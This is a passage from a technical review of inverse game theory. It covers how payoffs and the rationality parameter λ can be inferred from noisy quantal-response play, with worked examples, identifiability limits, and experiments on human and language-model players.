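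$$0.362\,\theta_1-0.638\,\theta_2=0.088,\qquad 0.522\,\theta_1-0.478\,\theta_2=0.567$$

The solution is θ₁ = 2.00 and θ₂ = 0.99, which is correct up to the rounding of the probabilities.

The determinant of this system is *p* − *q*, so the rank condition fails when the two probabilities are equal. In equilibrium, that happens only if θ₁ = θ₂. Both players then choose each action half the time, and both equations reduce to θ₁ = θ₂. The players behave the same here whether they are playing for a penny or a thousand pounds, so the observer cannot infer the stakes, even with λ known.

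If we drop the assumption that Row wins nothing when the actions differ, all four payoffs are free but there are still only two equations, which leaves two dimensions undetermined. One of them corresponds to adding the same amount to all four payoffs, which changes neither equation. The other is more serious. For example, the two tables below both produce *p* = 0.522 and *q* = 0.362 at λ = 1.

| Outcome | Row's winnings, diagonal game | Row's winnings, additive game |
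|---|---|---|
| Both choose first action | 2 | 0.652 |
| Row first, Column second | 0 | 0.087 |
| Row second, Column first | 0 | 0.565 |
| Both choose second action | 1 | 0 |

In the additive game, Row gains 0.087 by choosing its first action whatever Column does, and Column saves 0.565 by choosing its second action whatever Row does. In the diagonal game, each player's best action depends entirely on what the other is likely to do. Play in the two games would also diverge if the players became more rational. As λ grows, both players in the diagonal game come to choose their first action a third of the time, while in the additive game Row comes to always choose its first action and Column its second.

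Without assumptions about features, (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) + 1 dimensions of the payoff table generally remain free. In the diagonal game, all the missing information comes from the two zeros, which the analyst assumed rather than inferred from play.

### Estimating the payoffs from a finite record

In practice, the observer has a record of *N* rounds. Liao and colleagues first estimate the policies by counting how often each player takes each action. They put these frequencies into *X* and *y* and choose the θ that minimises the squared length of *X*θ − *y*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of the resulting payoff table, summed over its entries, is at most of order

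$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

The error itself therefore shrinks like 1/√*N*, and ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the data.

This formula omits constants that can be large. In the diagonal game, the observer divides by *p* − *q*, which is only 0.16, so small errors in the frequencies become big errors in the payoffs. A standard error calculation gives a typical error in θ₁ of about 0.4 after 1,000 rounds and 0.13 after 10,000.

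If the rank condition fails, least squares can be badly misleading. Suppose θ₁ = θ₂, so that both true probabilities are 0.5. In a record of 2,500 rounds, an observed frequency is typically off by about one percentage point. If Row's frequency is 0.50 and Column's is 0.51, the solution at λ = 1 is θ = (1.96, 2.04). Swapping the two frequencies gives (−1.96, −2.04). Sampling error makes the two equations look independent, so the observer gets a precise-looking answer whose sign depends on chance.

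For such cases, Liao and colleagues construct a confidence set, which contains every θ that comes close enough to solving the estimated equations:

$$\hat\Theta=\big\{\theta:\ \lVert\hat X\theta-\hat y\rVert^2\le\kappa,\ \ \lVert\theta\rVert\le M\big\}$$

With a suitable tolerance κ that shrinks like 1/*N*, the estimated set contains all the feasible weights with high probability, and its Hausdorff distance from the feasible set shrinks like 1/√*N*. More data therefore helps the observer recover the feasible set, but does not identify the true weights within it. The observer has to choose the bound *M* on the length of θ using information other than the data. In the game with θ₁ = θ₂, *M* is the highest stakes the observer is willing to consider.

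An observer who needs a single answer can take the shortest θ that solves the equations. If the rows of *X* are linearly independent, the estimate of this shortest solution also converges at the rate 1/√*N*. Liao and colleagues recommend it for stability, and it avoids very large payoffs, but it need not be close to the true θ. With all four payoffs free in the example above, the shortest solution is almost exactly the additive game, shifted so that the payoffs average zero. An observer who used it would conclude that the players had little strategic reason to consider each other's choices.

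### Games with several steps

In a zero-sum Markov game with *H* steps, the players' choices depend on the payoff now and on what they expect to follow. Let *Q*ₕ(*s*, *a*, *b*) be the payoff-to-go, which is Row's reward at step *h* plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q_h(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}(s')$$

The value *V*ₕ(*s*) is Row's expected payoff-to-go in state *s*, plus Row's entropy bonus minus Column's. In each state, the players behave as if they were playing a matrix game with payoffs *Q*ₕ(*s*, ·, ·), so the method for matrix games applies to the payoffs-to-go. Liao and colleagues obtain the rewards in a second stage.

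1. For each step and state, estimate both policies from the frequencies of the actions.
2. Stack the linear equations from all the states and solve them for the weights of the payoffs-to-go. With *S* states there are *S*(*m* + *n* − 2) equations for *d* weights, so the rank condition is easier to meet than in a single matrix game.
3. Compute the value of each state from the payoffs-to-go and the policies.
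4. Estimate the transition probabilities by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.
5. Subtract the discounted expected value of the next state from each payoff-to-go, which leaves the reward.

If several sets of weights fit, the algorithm carries the whole confidence set through these stages and returns a set of reward functions.

Liao and colleagues state that the reward at step *h* is unique if and only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. This is stricter than necessary. The formula for *r*ₕ uses only *Q*ₕ and *V*ₕ₊₁, so it is enough for the condition to hold at steps *h* and *h* + 1.

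The linear features matter more here than in a matrix game because they have to rule out constant shifts in the payoffs-to-go. Adding a constant to every payoff-to-go in one state leaves the players' policies in that state unchanged, but it raises the state's value and so alters the rewards inferred at the previous step.

The error in the rewards shrinks like 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of recorded episodes, provided that the players visit every state with some minimum probability at every step. This condition is hard to meet when the state space is large, so Liao and colleagues offer a variant that also assumes a parametric form for the policies and fits it by maximum likelihood. Data from frequently visited states then help to estimate behaviour in rare ones, and the guarantee covers the average error over the states the players visit.

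### Results in simulation

Liao and colleagues tested the method on simulated players who followed an exact QRE with λ = 0.5, repeating each experiment 100 times. The simulations therefore test the statistical estimation but not the assumption that players follow a QRE.

In the first matrix game, one player had four actions and the other had six, and two weights, 0.8 and −0.6, determined the payoffs. As the record grew from a thousand rounds to a million, the errors in the weights and the payoff table fell at close to the predicted rate. In the second game, each player had six actions, and there were six weights. The rank condition failed because of dependence among the equations, even though there were ten equations for the six weights. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the QRE computed from them converged to the true QRE.

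The Markov game had four states, five actions for each player and six steps. The table shows the average error in the reward tables and in the policies computed from them. The policy error is the sum of the two players' total variation distances. A distance of 0.01 means that two policies place 1% of their probability on different actions.

| Sample size | Reward error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
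| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Liao and colleagues read these results as confirming that the method is consistent, meaning that its errors vanish as the data grow. The policy errors support this, since ten times the data reduced them by a factor of 2.9, close to the predicted √10 ≈ 3.2. The reward errors are less convincing because they fell by a factor of only 1.7, and by just 8% when the sample doubled from 50,000 to 100,000. Each step's reward table has 100 entries, so an error of 1.44 is roughly 0.14 per entry. Some of the remaining error may reflect which member of a confidence set the algorithm reports.

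A small policy error shows that the inferred payoffs reproduce the behaviour used to estimate them, but it is weak evidence about what the players would do in other circumstances. A planner who wants to change one player's policy needs to know the payoffs that a fixed pair of policies may not determine.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The method needs the right λ. Virk and colleagues ran it on random games with ten actions each, five weights, a true temperature of 2 (λ = 0.5) and 10,000 samples. They scaled the true weights to have length 1. The average error in the weights was 0.14 with the correct temperature, 0.50 when they assumed a temperature of 1, and 1.04 when they assumed 4. The equations predict these larger errors, since the estimated weights grow or shrink in proportion to the assumed temperature, while their relative sizes stay the same. Estimating λ along with the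 payoffs is a separate problem.

Wrong features can do more damage than a wrong λ, and the observer may not notice. Suppose the players are playing the additive game, but the observer assumes that Row wins nothing when the actions differ. The method then returns θ = (2, 1) with a perfect fit, because two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution. Wrong features are easier to detect in a game with more equations than weights, because they usually leave a discrepancy that doesn't shrink as the record grows.

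The game also has to be exactly zero-sum. Suppose Row has the payoffs of the diagonal game, but Column loses only half of what Row wins. At λ = 1, the players choose their first actions with probabilities 0.561 and 0.415. An observer who treats the game as zero-sum infers θ = (0.63, 0.03) instead of (2, 1), and the fit is again perfect. The observer makes the same error if the stakes are equal but Column's λ is half of Row's. The zero-sum assumption is probably the most worrying one outside sport and parlour games, because competing firms or drivers usually share some interests. Liao and colleagues list general-sum games and nonlinear payoffs as future work.

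Liao and colleagues assume that the rounds are independent draws from a single equilibrium. Players who are still learning violate this assumption. If Row chooses its first action 90% of the time in the first half of the record and 10% in the second, the overall frequency is 50% and the log-odds are zero, which doesn't describe Row's behaviour in either half.

Finally, the players must take every action often enough. The equations use the logarithm of each action's probability, and the estimate is minus infinity for an action that never appears in the record. A record of 1,000 rounds has a 90% chance of missing an action that the player takes once in 10,000. If an action appears n times, the error in its log-odds is about 1/√n, so four appearances leave an error of about 0.5. The bound for Markov games applies only when the number of episodes exceeds a threshold that grows with the inverse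 square of the smallest action probability. For a game the size of the one in the experiment, the threshold would be at least 69,000 episodes at 95% confidence, even if all states and actions were equally likely. The method evidently works with fewer episodes, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will.

Barbara and colleagues prove that the difficulty rare actions cause under exact Nash play persists in zero-sum games. If the players take every action they use with at least some probability π, the number of rounds needed to estimate the feasible set is of order

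$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\frac{1}{1-\pi}}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the time it takes to see every action at least once, about 300 rounds for π = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The second is the time it then takes to estimate the players' policies accurately enough. Under Nash play, all the actions a player uses must be equally good for it, so a rare action is no worse than a common one. Under logit play, an action's rarity reveals how much worse it is, but the observer has to see the action many times to measure this.

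### Choosing payoffs for noisy players

A designer who wants to influence the players can use the same equations. In *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022) start from a desired outcome and look for payoffs that make it the QRE. They allow any number of players and do not require the game to be zero-sum, so they must ensure that the players cannot settle on another equilibrium.

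They work with costs, which the players try to make small. The cost to player *i* of each of its actions is the corresponding entry of

$$b_i+\sum_j C_{ij}\,x_j$$

where *x*ⱼ is player *j*'s policy, *b*ᵢ lists the costs that do not depend on anyone's policy, and *C*ᵢⱼ describes how player *j*'s policy affects player *i*'s costs. Put all the blocks *C*ᵢⱼ into one large matrix *C*. Yu and colleagues prove that the QRE is unique, at any finite λ, if *C* + *C*ᵀ is positive semidefinite and the blocks *C*ᵢᵢ are symmetric. Positive semidefinite means that *z*ᵀ*Cz* ≥ 0 for every vector *z*. If *z* is a change in everyone's policies, *Cz* is the resulting change in costs, so the condition requires that a joint move towards certain actions never makes those actions cheaper on balance.

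In a zero-sum game, one player's saving is the other's cost, so *z*ᵀ*Cz* is always zero and the condition holds. The stag hunt violates it because hunting stag becomes more attractive to both hunters as both do more of it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a unique QRE, and the stag hunt still has one when λ is below 2.

If the designer wants each player to choose one particular action, a semidefinite program finds the smallest *C* that satisfies the condition and makes each target action better for its player than the alternatives by a chosen margin. If the designer only has a score for outcomes, Yu and colleagues use bilevel optimisation. They compute the QRE for the current *C*, differentiate the score through the equilibrium equations, step *C* in the direction that improves the score, and then move it to the nearest matrix that satisfies the condition. This problem is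 not convex, so the procedure may find only a local optimum.

In Yu and colleagues' first example, four rovers stand at the points of a compass, and each wants to reach the opposite point. The direct path has length 2, and the two semicircular paths have length π. At a temperature of 0.1 (λ = 10), almost every rover takes the direct path, and they collide in the middle. The designer wants all four to go round counterclockwise. For a rover to do so 98% of the time, the cost of the direct path must rise by about 1.6 relative to that of the counterclockwise path, of which 1.14 cancels the difference in length and 0.46 overcomes the noise. Both of their methods found suitable matrices, and larger matrices brought the rovers closer to the target.

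The second example has three drone-delivery companies, each based in a different part of Austin, Texas. A delivery costs 1 in a company's home area, 1.5 in an adjacent area and 1.8 anywhere else, so without intervention the companies serve little beyond their home areas. The score penalises leaving any of the nine areas with little service. As Yu and colleagues allowed larger entries in *C*, which they interpret as tolls and subsidies, service became almost equal across the nine areas.

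Yu and colleagues describe the work as a preliminary proof of concept. Their method requires listing every action, which is impractical for large games. They concede that the problem is trivial when the target is one action per player, since the designer can give those actions the lowest costs. Both examples assume that the designer knows λ and the existing costs.

If the costs are unknown, Yu and colleagues suggest inferring them first, but the data may not fully determine them. Suppose an outsider pays Row a subsidy of 1 for choosing its second action in the two games that both produced *p* = 0.522 and *q* = 0.362. In the diagonal game, Row's probability of choosing its first action falls to 36%, and Column's rises to 48%. In the additive game, Row's falls to 29% and Column's stays at 36%. The designer could not have predicted from the original play which of these would happen, but could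 tell the two games apart from the players' response to the subsidy.

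## When the players' degree of rationality is also unknown

An observer has to divide log-odds by λ to turn them into rewards, but in practice the observer doesn't know λ. In the diagonal game from earlier, the prize is 2 when both players choose their first action and 1 when both choose their second. At λ = 1, Row chooses its first action with probability 0.522 and Column with probability 0.362. If we double the prizes to 4 and 2 and halve λ to 0.5, neither probability changes, because λ and the rewards enter the logit formula only as a product. An observer therefore can't distinguish a careful player with small stakes from a careless one with large stakes, however long they watch.

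### Assuming the size of the reward

Virk and colleagues estimate the rewards and λ together, in a method they call Blind Inverse Game Theory. They keep the zero-sum setting of Liao and colleagues, with known features and unknown weights θ. If ℓ is the list of observed log-odds, the equations are

$$\lambda\,X\theta=\ell$$

This system is linear in θ when λ is known, but bilinear when λ is also unknown, because λ multiplies θ. If (θ, λ) is a solution, then so is (*k*θ, λ/*k*) for every positive *k*. Virk and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that the length of θ is a known number *C*.

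They prove that exactly one pair (θ, λ) then fits the observed policies if and only if *X* has full column rank and play is not uniform. Full rank already implies non-uniform play. Uniform play would make all the log-odds zero, so *X*θ = 0, and with full rank the only solution is θ = 0, which does not have length *C*. In the diagonal game, both conditions fail when the two prizes are equal. Knowing *C* then gives the observer the prizes, up to their sign, but does not restrict λ.

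The estimator, called normalised least squares, fits the product β = λθ and then splits it:

$$\hat\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\ell,\qquad \hat\lambda=\frac{\lVert\hat\beta\rVert}{C},\qquad \hat\theta=\frac{\hat\beta}{\hat\lambda}$$

In the diagonal game, the probabilities above give β = (2.00, 0.99), which has length 2.23. An observer who assumes *C* = 1 gets λ = 2.23 and θ = (0.90, 0.44). An observer who assumes the true length, *C* = √5, gets λ = 1.00 and very nearly the true prizes. The data determine only the direction of θ, which here means that the first prize is worth about twice the second, while the size of the prizes depends on the assumed value of *C*.

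If the players take every action with at least some minimum probability, the errors in θ and in the temperature 1/λ both shrink like 1/√*N*, as the error in θ does when λ is known. In simulated games with ten actions per player and five weights, the slopes of the errors on a log-log plot were −0.49 and −0.48, compared with the predicted −0.5. Virk and colleagues found similar slopes in a simulated Markov game with eight states, even when they estimated the transition probabilities from the same record.

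With 10,000 samples, the blind method's average error in θ was 0.124, compared with 0.140 for the method of Liao and colleagues with the correct temperature. This doesn't show that ignorance of λ is harmless, because only the blind method was given the true length of θ. With five weights, fixing the length removes one of the five directions in which the estimate can be wrong, which would cut the error by about a tenth if errors were equally large in every direction. That is close to the difference between the two results, so the experiment mainly shows that knowing the length of θ helps about as much as knowing the temperature.

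Virk and colleagues also tried values of *C* from a tenth to ten times the true length. The error in the direction of θ stayed low, and the estimated temperature rose in proportion to *C*. This follows from the algebra, because *C* enters the calculation only after the least-squares step. An analyst will rarely know the right value of *C*, which depends on the units of the features as well as on the stakes. Finding out one payoff in money would usually be easier and would fix the scale just as well.

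The direction is reliable only if both players have the same λ, as Virk and colleagues assume. Suppose Row has λ = 1 in the diagonal game and Column has λ = 0.5. The method then infers that the second prize is worth about 4% of the first, when it is worth half. In a larger zero-sum game, an observer could in principle estimate the ratio of the two λs as well, because the players share one payoff table and there may be more equations than unknowns. When each player has its own payoff table, the ambiguity applies to each player separately.

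### When the scale matters

An observer needs only the product λθ to predict how the same players would play another game built from the same features. The scale of θ matters when someone adds a payoff from outside. With prizes of 2 and 1 and λ = 1, the subsidy of 1 for Row's second action lowered Row's probability of choosing its first action from 52% to 36%. With prizes of 4 and 2 and λ = 0.5, the same subsidy lowers it only to 44%, because the payment is smaller relative to the prizes and Row is less sensitive to it.

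The payment also reveals λ. After it, Row's log-odds satisfy

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_1q-\beta_2(1-q)-\lambda$$

where β is known from the original play, and *p* and *q* are the new probabilities of the first actions. If the observer now sees *p* = 0.36 and *q* = 0.48, the equation gives λ = 1, up to rounding. This works because the observer knows the size of the payment, and it assumes that the payment doesn't change how carefully Row chooses.

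Comparing players also requires knowing the scale. If β is twice as long for one pair of players as for another, the first pair may be twice as sensitive to rewards, or its rewards may be twice as large. An observer who sets *C* = 1 for both pairs attributes the difference to rationality by assumption.

### Errors of any shape

So far λ has been the only unknown in the players' decision process. The logit formula also assumes a particular distribution for their errors, and Haile and colleagues showed how much depends on that assumption. Suppose one action is worth 1, another is worth 2, and a player chooses the worse one 90% of the time. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a simple way for random errors that average zero to produce this behavior. The player perceives the value of the better action correctly, but overrates the worse one by 2 with probability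 0.9 and underrates it by 18 with probability 0.1. These errors average zero and make the worse action look better 90% of the time.

Requiring both errors to have the same distribution doesn't help if they can be correlated. For example, the error on the better action could be uniform between −10 and 10, and the error on the worse action could be 2 higher, with any value above 10 wrapping round to the bottom of the range. Both errors are then uniform over the same range, but the worse action still looks best in 90% of cases.

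The argument extends to games. Given everyone's observed policy, each action has a fixed expected reward, so each player faces an ordinary choice problem. We can design each player's errors to produce exactly the frequencies we saw, which makes those frequencies a QRE. Since this works for any payoff table, Haile and colleagues conclude that behaviour in a single game contains no information about unknown payoffs unless we restrict the errors further.

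Goeree and colleagues reply that such errors are possible but not sensible. They define a regular QRE by four conditions on how a player responds to expected rewards:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- The probabilities change smoothly with the expected rewards.
- Raising the expected reward of one action, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
- An action with a higher expected reward is more likely than one with a lower expected reward.

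Consider a matching-pennies game where Row wins 9 for one of the two ways of matching and all the other payoffs are 1 or −1. In a regular QRE, Row must choose the action with the large prize at least half the time, and Column must choose the action that matches it between a sixth and half of the time. Together, these conditions rule out five-sixths of all possible pairs of probabilities.

In reward learning, the observer can use the last condition to infer the order of the expected rewards, but not the size of the gaps between them. In the diagonal game, Row chooses its first action more often than its second, so 0.362θ₁ must exceed 0.638θ₂. If both prizes are positive, the first is at least 1.76 times the second. This lower bound is close to the true ratio of 2 in this example, but the ordering gives no upper bound.

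The conditions are plausible but not guaranteed. They hold if the errors are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The errors are not interchangeable if a player finds some actions harder to judge than others. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the errors are normal with variance 10 for the first and 0.01 for the others. The player then picks the worst action about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues mention such examples, but knew of no systematic evidence of this behaviour.

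Haile and colleagues think that the most promising tests compare behaviour across games. They assume that the distribution of errors stays the same when the payoffs change, which they call invariance. If we rank the actions by how much their expected rewards rose from one game to the other, invariance implies that the probability of choosing one of the top *k* actions cannot fall, for any *k*. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) applies a related test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, to a series of matching-pennies experiments. It rejected QRE in the pooled data but could not reject quantal response for over half of the subjects individually. We would expect this if people respond noisily to rewards but differ in how they do so.

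*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) proposes a model that allows players' actions to be correlated and gives each action of each player its own tolerance for error. The model fitted human play in twelve games much better than logit QRE did. But in a two-by-two game it has four adjustable tolerances, while only three of the four outcome frequencies can vary independently. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for the model, and an observer who also had to infer the payoffs would learn even less from such a fit.

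### Separating aims from decision procedures

Regular QRE still assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, a decision procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's whole policy π and looks for pairs (*p*, *R*) for which *p*(*R*) = π.

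Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because the planner could return π whatever the rewards are. A gambler, for example, might keep playing a slot machine despite losing money on average. The table gives four explanations for this behavior. The first three are versions of Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions.

| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of the gambling |
|---|---|---|
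| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The gambler wants to play |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The gambler hates playing and always does the worst thing |
| Ignores rewards and follows π | 0 for everything | The gambler wants nothing and acts by rote |
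| Tries to win money but overestimates the odds | The money won or lost | The gambler is making a mistake |

Observing someone in more environments resolves some of the usual ambiguities in reward learning, but not this one, because each of the first three pairs reproduces the whole policy by construction. So whatever a helper does for the gambler, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the helper's regret at least half the worst possible regret.

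An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward function produces π.
2. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the first three explanations in the table.
3. These explanations are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest one.

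The negative of the true reward function also produces the same behaviour if the planner reverses the sign before it starts. The program is only a few symbols longer.

A difference of a few lines could still matter, because in the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. An advantage of 20 bits makes an explanation about a million times as likely. If the true explanation were the simplest, it might be much more probable than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that the true explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. It would have to account for, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is persuasive, but they offer it only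 as a conjecture.

People infer each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do so, people must share assumptions that they did not learn by observing behaviour, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Some of these can be very weak. In the equations of Virk and colleagues, (−θ, −λ) fits the data as well as (θ, λ), and requiring λ to be positive excludes the first pair. This assumes that players tend to choose what they want, which no record of their choices could confirm.

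Strong assumptions about rationality can also mislead an observer, even with a single decision-maker. Suppose someone wants to save money but gives in to temptation and spends it on eight days out of ten. An observer using a logit model with any positive λ will infer that this person prefers spending, and will grow more confident as the record gets longer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, which found that systematic mistakes lead to this kind of wrong inference under the noisy-rationality model. Evans and colleagues instead inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This works well when the observer's list of candidate biases includes the right one.

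Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks whose rewards are known, then use it to infer rewards in tasks where they are unknown. For logit players, this means estimating λ in one game and using that estimate in another.

### Does λ carry over for people?

The evidence on human subjects is mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma and pricing experiments described earlier, λ carried over fairly well. But Haile and colleagues note that most studies fit a new λ to each treatment. Among those that tested a fixed error distribution, one found that it worked in the traveller's dilemma, where two players name prices or claims, another rejected it, and a third found that it predicted behaviour poorly across games. The best-fitting λ also changed as subjects gained experience. Even within one game, lopsided matching pennies, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber had to give the two players different λs to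 fit their behaviour, which is a problem for methods that assume both players share one λ.

The size of the stakes seems to be a large part of the trouble. If someone prefers one option 60% of the time and λ stays fixed, multiplying all the payoffs by ten should raise this to 98%. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred, and choices became no less variable. A power law fitted better:

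$$\pi(a)=\frac{u(a)^{1/\mu}}{\sum_{a'}u(a')^{1/\mu}}$$

Here μ measures the noise and all rewards are positive. The formula follows from errors that multiply the rewards instead of adding to them, so the errors grow in proportion to the rewards. Under this rule, multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the choice probabilities. An observer using it would treat the log-odds as evidence about the ratio of two rewards, whereas an observer using the logit rule would treat them as evidence about the difference.

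Researchers often account for stakes by rescaling the payoffs before they fit or apply λ. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), which models people choosing between AI services, takes human estimates of λ of 4 to 16 from games with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its users have about half a cent at stake, so it divides these estimates by 0.005 to get a range of 800 to 3,200. This rescaling assumes that people take as much care over half a cent as the original subjects took over their prizes. The experiment by Laury and Holt supports that assumption for larger sums, but it is less plausible for sums that many people would ignore.

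### Does λ carry over for language models?

Experiments with language models are easy to repeat, but a fitted λ is even harder to interpret. A model produces text by sampling from a softmax distribution over possible next words, and the user can often set the temperature. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* points out that a fitted λ combines the effect of this temperature with the model's response to payoffs.

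That audit fitted λ to several models in two games. In a bluffing game, the estimates for the five models with usable data ranged from 0.53 to 1.11. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimates for models with usable data were all zero, with upper bounds below 0.002. A λ of zero would normally mean random play, yet about 90% of valid responses were cooperative. The estimates were zero because the models' choices scored no better than random ones on the payoff formula used in the fit. That formula gave the value of continued cooperation a small weight, which the experimenters fixed in advance. If that weight was too low for these models, the zero estimates came from a wrong reward function rather than a lack of rationality.

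The bluffing estimates are not very reliable either. The fit used simplified payoffs rather than those of the game as played, and a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as QRE. When the experimenters rewrote the instructions without the story, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59%.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, varied the stakes directly in a matching-pennies game played by six language models. Row's prize for matching on one action, Top, was two, four or eight times a base amount. When it was eight times the base, the models that reasoned before answering chose Top at least 95% of the time, as human subjects had. Raising every prize tenfold changed no model's average choice share by more than 4.4 percentage points. The models' choices were often already close to deterministic,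 so they had little room to become sharper, but the result does not support a λ that stays fixed when payoffs are measured in dollars.

Foster's results are also evidence against assuming that both players have the same λ. With the largest prize, GPT-6 Luna chose Top at least 95% of the time as Row, but as Column it still chose the losing reply, Left, 23% of the time. If we treat these frequencies as a QRE, Luna's λ as Row is more than twice its λ as Column.

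Choice frequencies can be misleading. As Column, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose Left 47% of the time with each of the two larger prizes. An observer who applied the logit formula would conclude that it was nearly indifferent or hardly responded to payoffs. But Foster had varied the order in which the prompt listed the actions, and the model chose the first one listed in 95.5% of its replies, so an opponent who knew the order could have predicted almost every choice. An observer therefore has to check that the variation is noise and not a response to some detail of the situation before inferring rewards from log-odds.

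In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) avoid the problem of stakes by using the same payoff scale throughout. They gave four open models all 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the outcomes from 1 to 4, and compared the models' choices with people's. They fitted one λ to each model across all the games, assuming that players expect a random opponent. The three older models (two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1) responded to payoff gaps about twice as strongly as people did. GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, had a λ in the human range but chose the action favoured by game theory more often than the other three. When they also fitted the depth of reasoning, they estimated GPT-OSS at about level 2, and the other models and the people near level 1. GPT-OSS therefore differed most importantly in its apparent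 beliefs about the opponent, which λ alone does not capture.

They also found that λ is hard to estimate for a nearly deterministic player. If the better action is worth 1 more than the other, a player with λ = 8 chooses it 99.97% of the time, and one with λ = 16 chooses it more than 99.9999% of the time. Telling these players apart would take thousands of choices.

With language models, researchers can look inside the system for evidence about the planner instead of relying only on choices. Ferraz and colleagues recorded the models' internal activations and found a signal that tracked how strongly the payoffs favoured an action. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 chose almost identically, but after controlling for the payoffs, the researchers found that the strength of this signal predicted choices only in the instruction-tuned version.

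## Learning reward functions from long recorded interactions

The methods described so far start from a table of how often each player takes each action in each state. An observer can't build such a table for three robots moving freely around a room, because the same positions and speeds hardly ever recur. The observer can't compute the game's equilibria either. Yu and colleagues (2019) designed multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL) for games like this. The method uses neural networks to represent the rewards and policies. It requires recorded play and a simulator for trying out new policies, but no formula for the dynamics.

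### Maximum entropy with one player

With a single player, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning extends the logit formula from actions to whole trajectories. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions, and its probability is

$$p_\omega(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z_\omega}\,P(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_\omega(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where *P*(τ) is the chance of the state changes given the actions, ω stands for the parameters of the reward function, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter λ is fixed at 1. The observer chooses ω to maximise the likelihood of the record, which means making the recorded trajectories' rewards high compared with log *Z*. Since *Z* sums over every possible trajectory, it is usually out of reach. With five actions and 50 steps, there are already about 10³⁵ sequences of actions.

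### An equilibrium built by taking turns

With several players, the observer also needs the probability of each joint action. A QRE defines this only implicitly, as the solution to a set of equations. Yu and colleagues propose the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), which they define by a procedure. For a game played once, the procedure works as follows.

1. Give every player an arbitrary action.
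2. Take one player, hold the others' current actions fixed, and redraw that player's action from its logit response to them.
3. Do the same for the next player, and keep going round.

The LSBRE is the distribution of joint actions after many rounds. Every action has some chance of being drawn in each round, so the process settles into the same distribution wherever it starts. In a Markov game, the process runs at every time step, starting from the last and working backward, with long-run returns in place of rewards.

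Unlike players in a QRE, who respond to each other's policies, players in an LSBRE respond to each other's actual actions, so their actions are correlated. For example, the stag hunt at λ = 4 has three QREs but only one LSBRE, in which the hunters act as if each knew what the other was doing: both hunt stag 49% of the time, both hunt hare 49% of the time, and they choose differently the other 2%.

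An observer who assumes an LSBRE can therefore infer the wrong rewards from players who choose independently. Suppose the hunters are in the QRE where each chooses stag 98% of the time. Row then chooses stag equally often whether Column hunts stag or hare. The observer concludes that stag is better for Row by 0.96 in both cases, but hare is better by 1 when Column hunts hare.

### Each player's choice given the others'

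The LSBRE has no closed formula in general, so the observer can't compute the likelihood of the recorded joint actions. Yu and colleagues use a pseudolikelihood instead, an approximation that the statistician Julian Besag introduced in 1975. It multiplies together each player's probability of its own action given what the others did. In logarithms, the observer maximises

$$\sum_{m}\sum_t\sum_i \log\pi_i\big(a_i^{m,t}\mid a_{-i}^{m,t},s^{m,t};\omega_i\big)$$

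where *m* runs over trajectories, *t* over time steps and *i* over players, and *a*₋ᵢ is the other players' actions. Each term is a logit formula that sums over only one player's actions. Ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, but their ten separate formulas involve only 50 terms.

Yu and colleagues justify this substitution in the limit of many trajectories, assuming the trajectories are independent draws from an LSBRE generated by some reward function in the model. They prove that as the number of trajectories grows, the pseudolikelihood has, with probability approaching 1, a stationary point that approaches the maximiser of the true likelihood. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this point, or that only one reward function maximises the likelihood.

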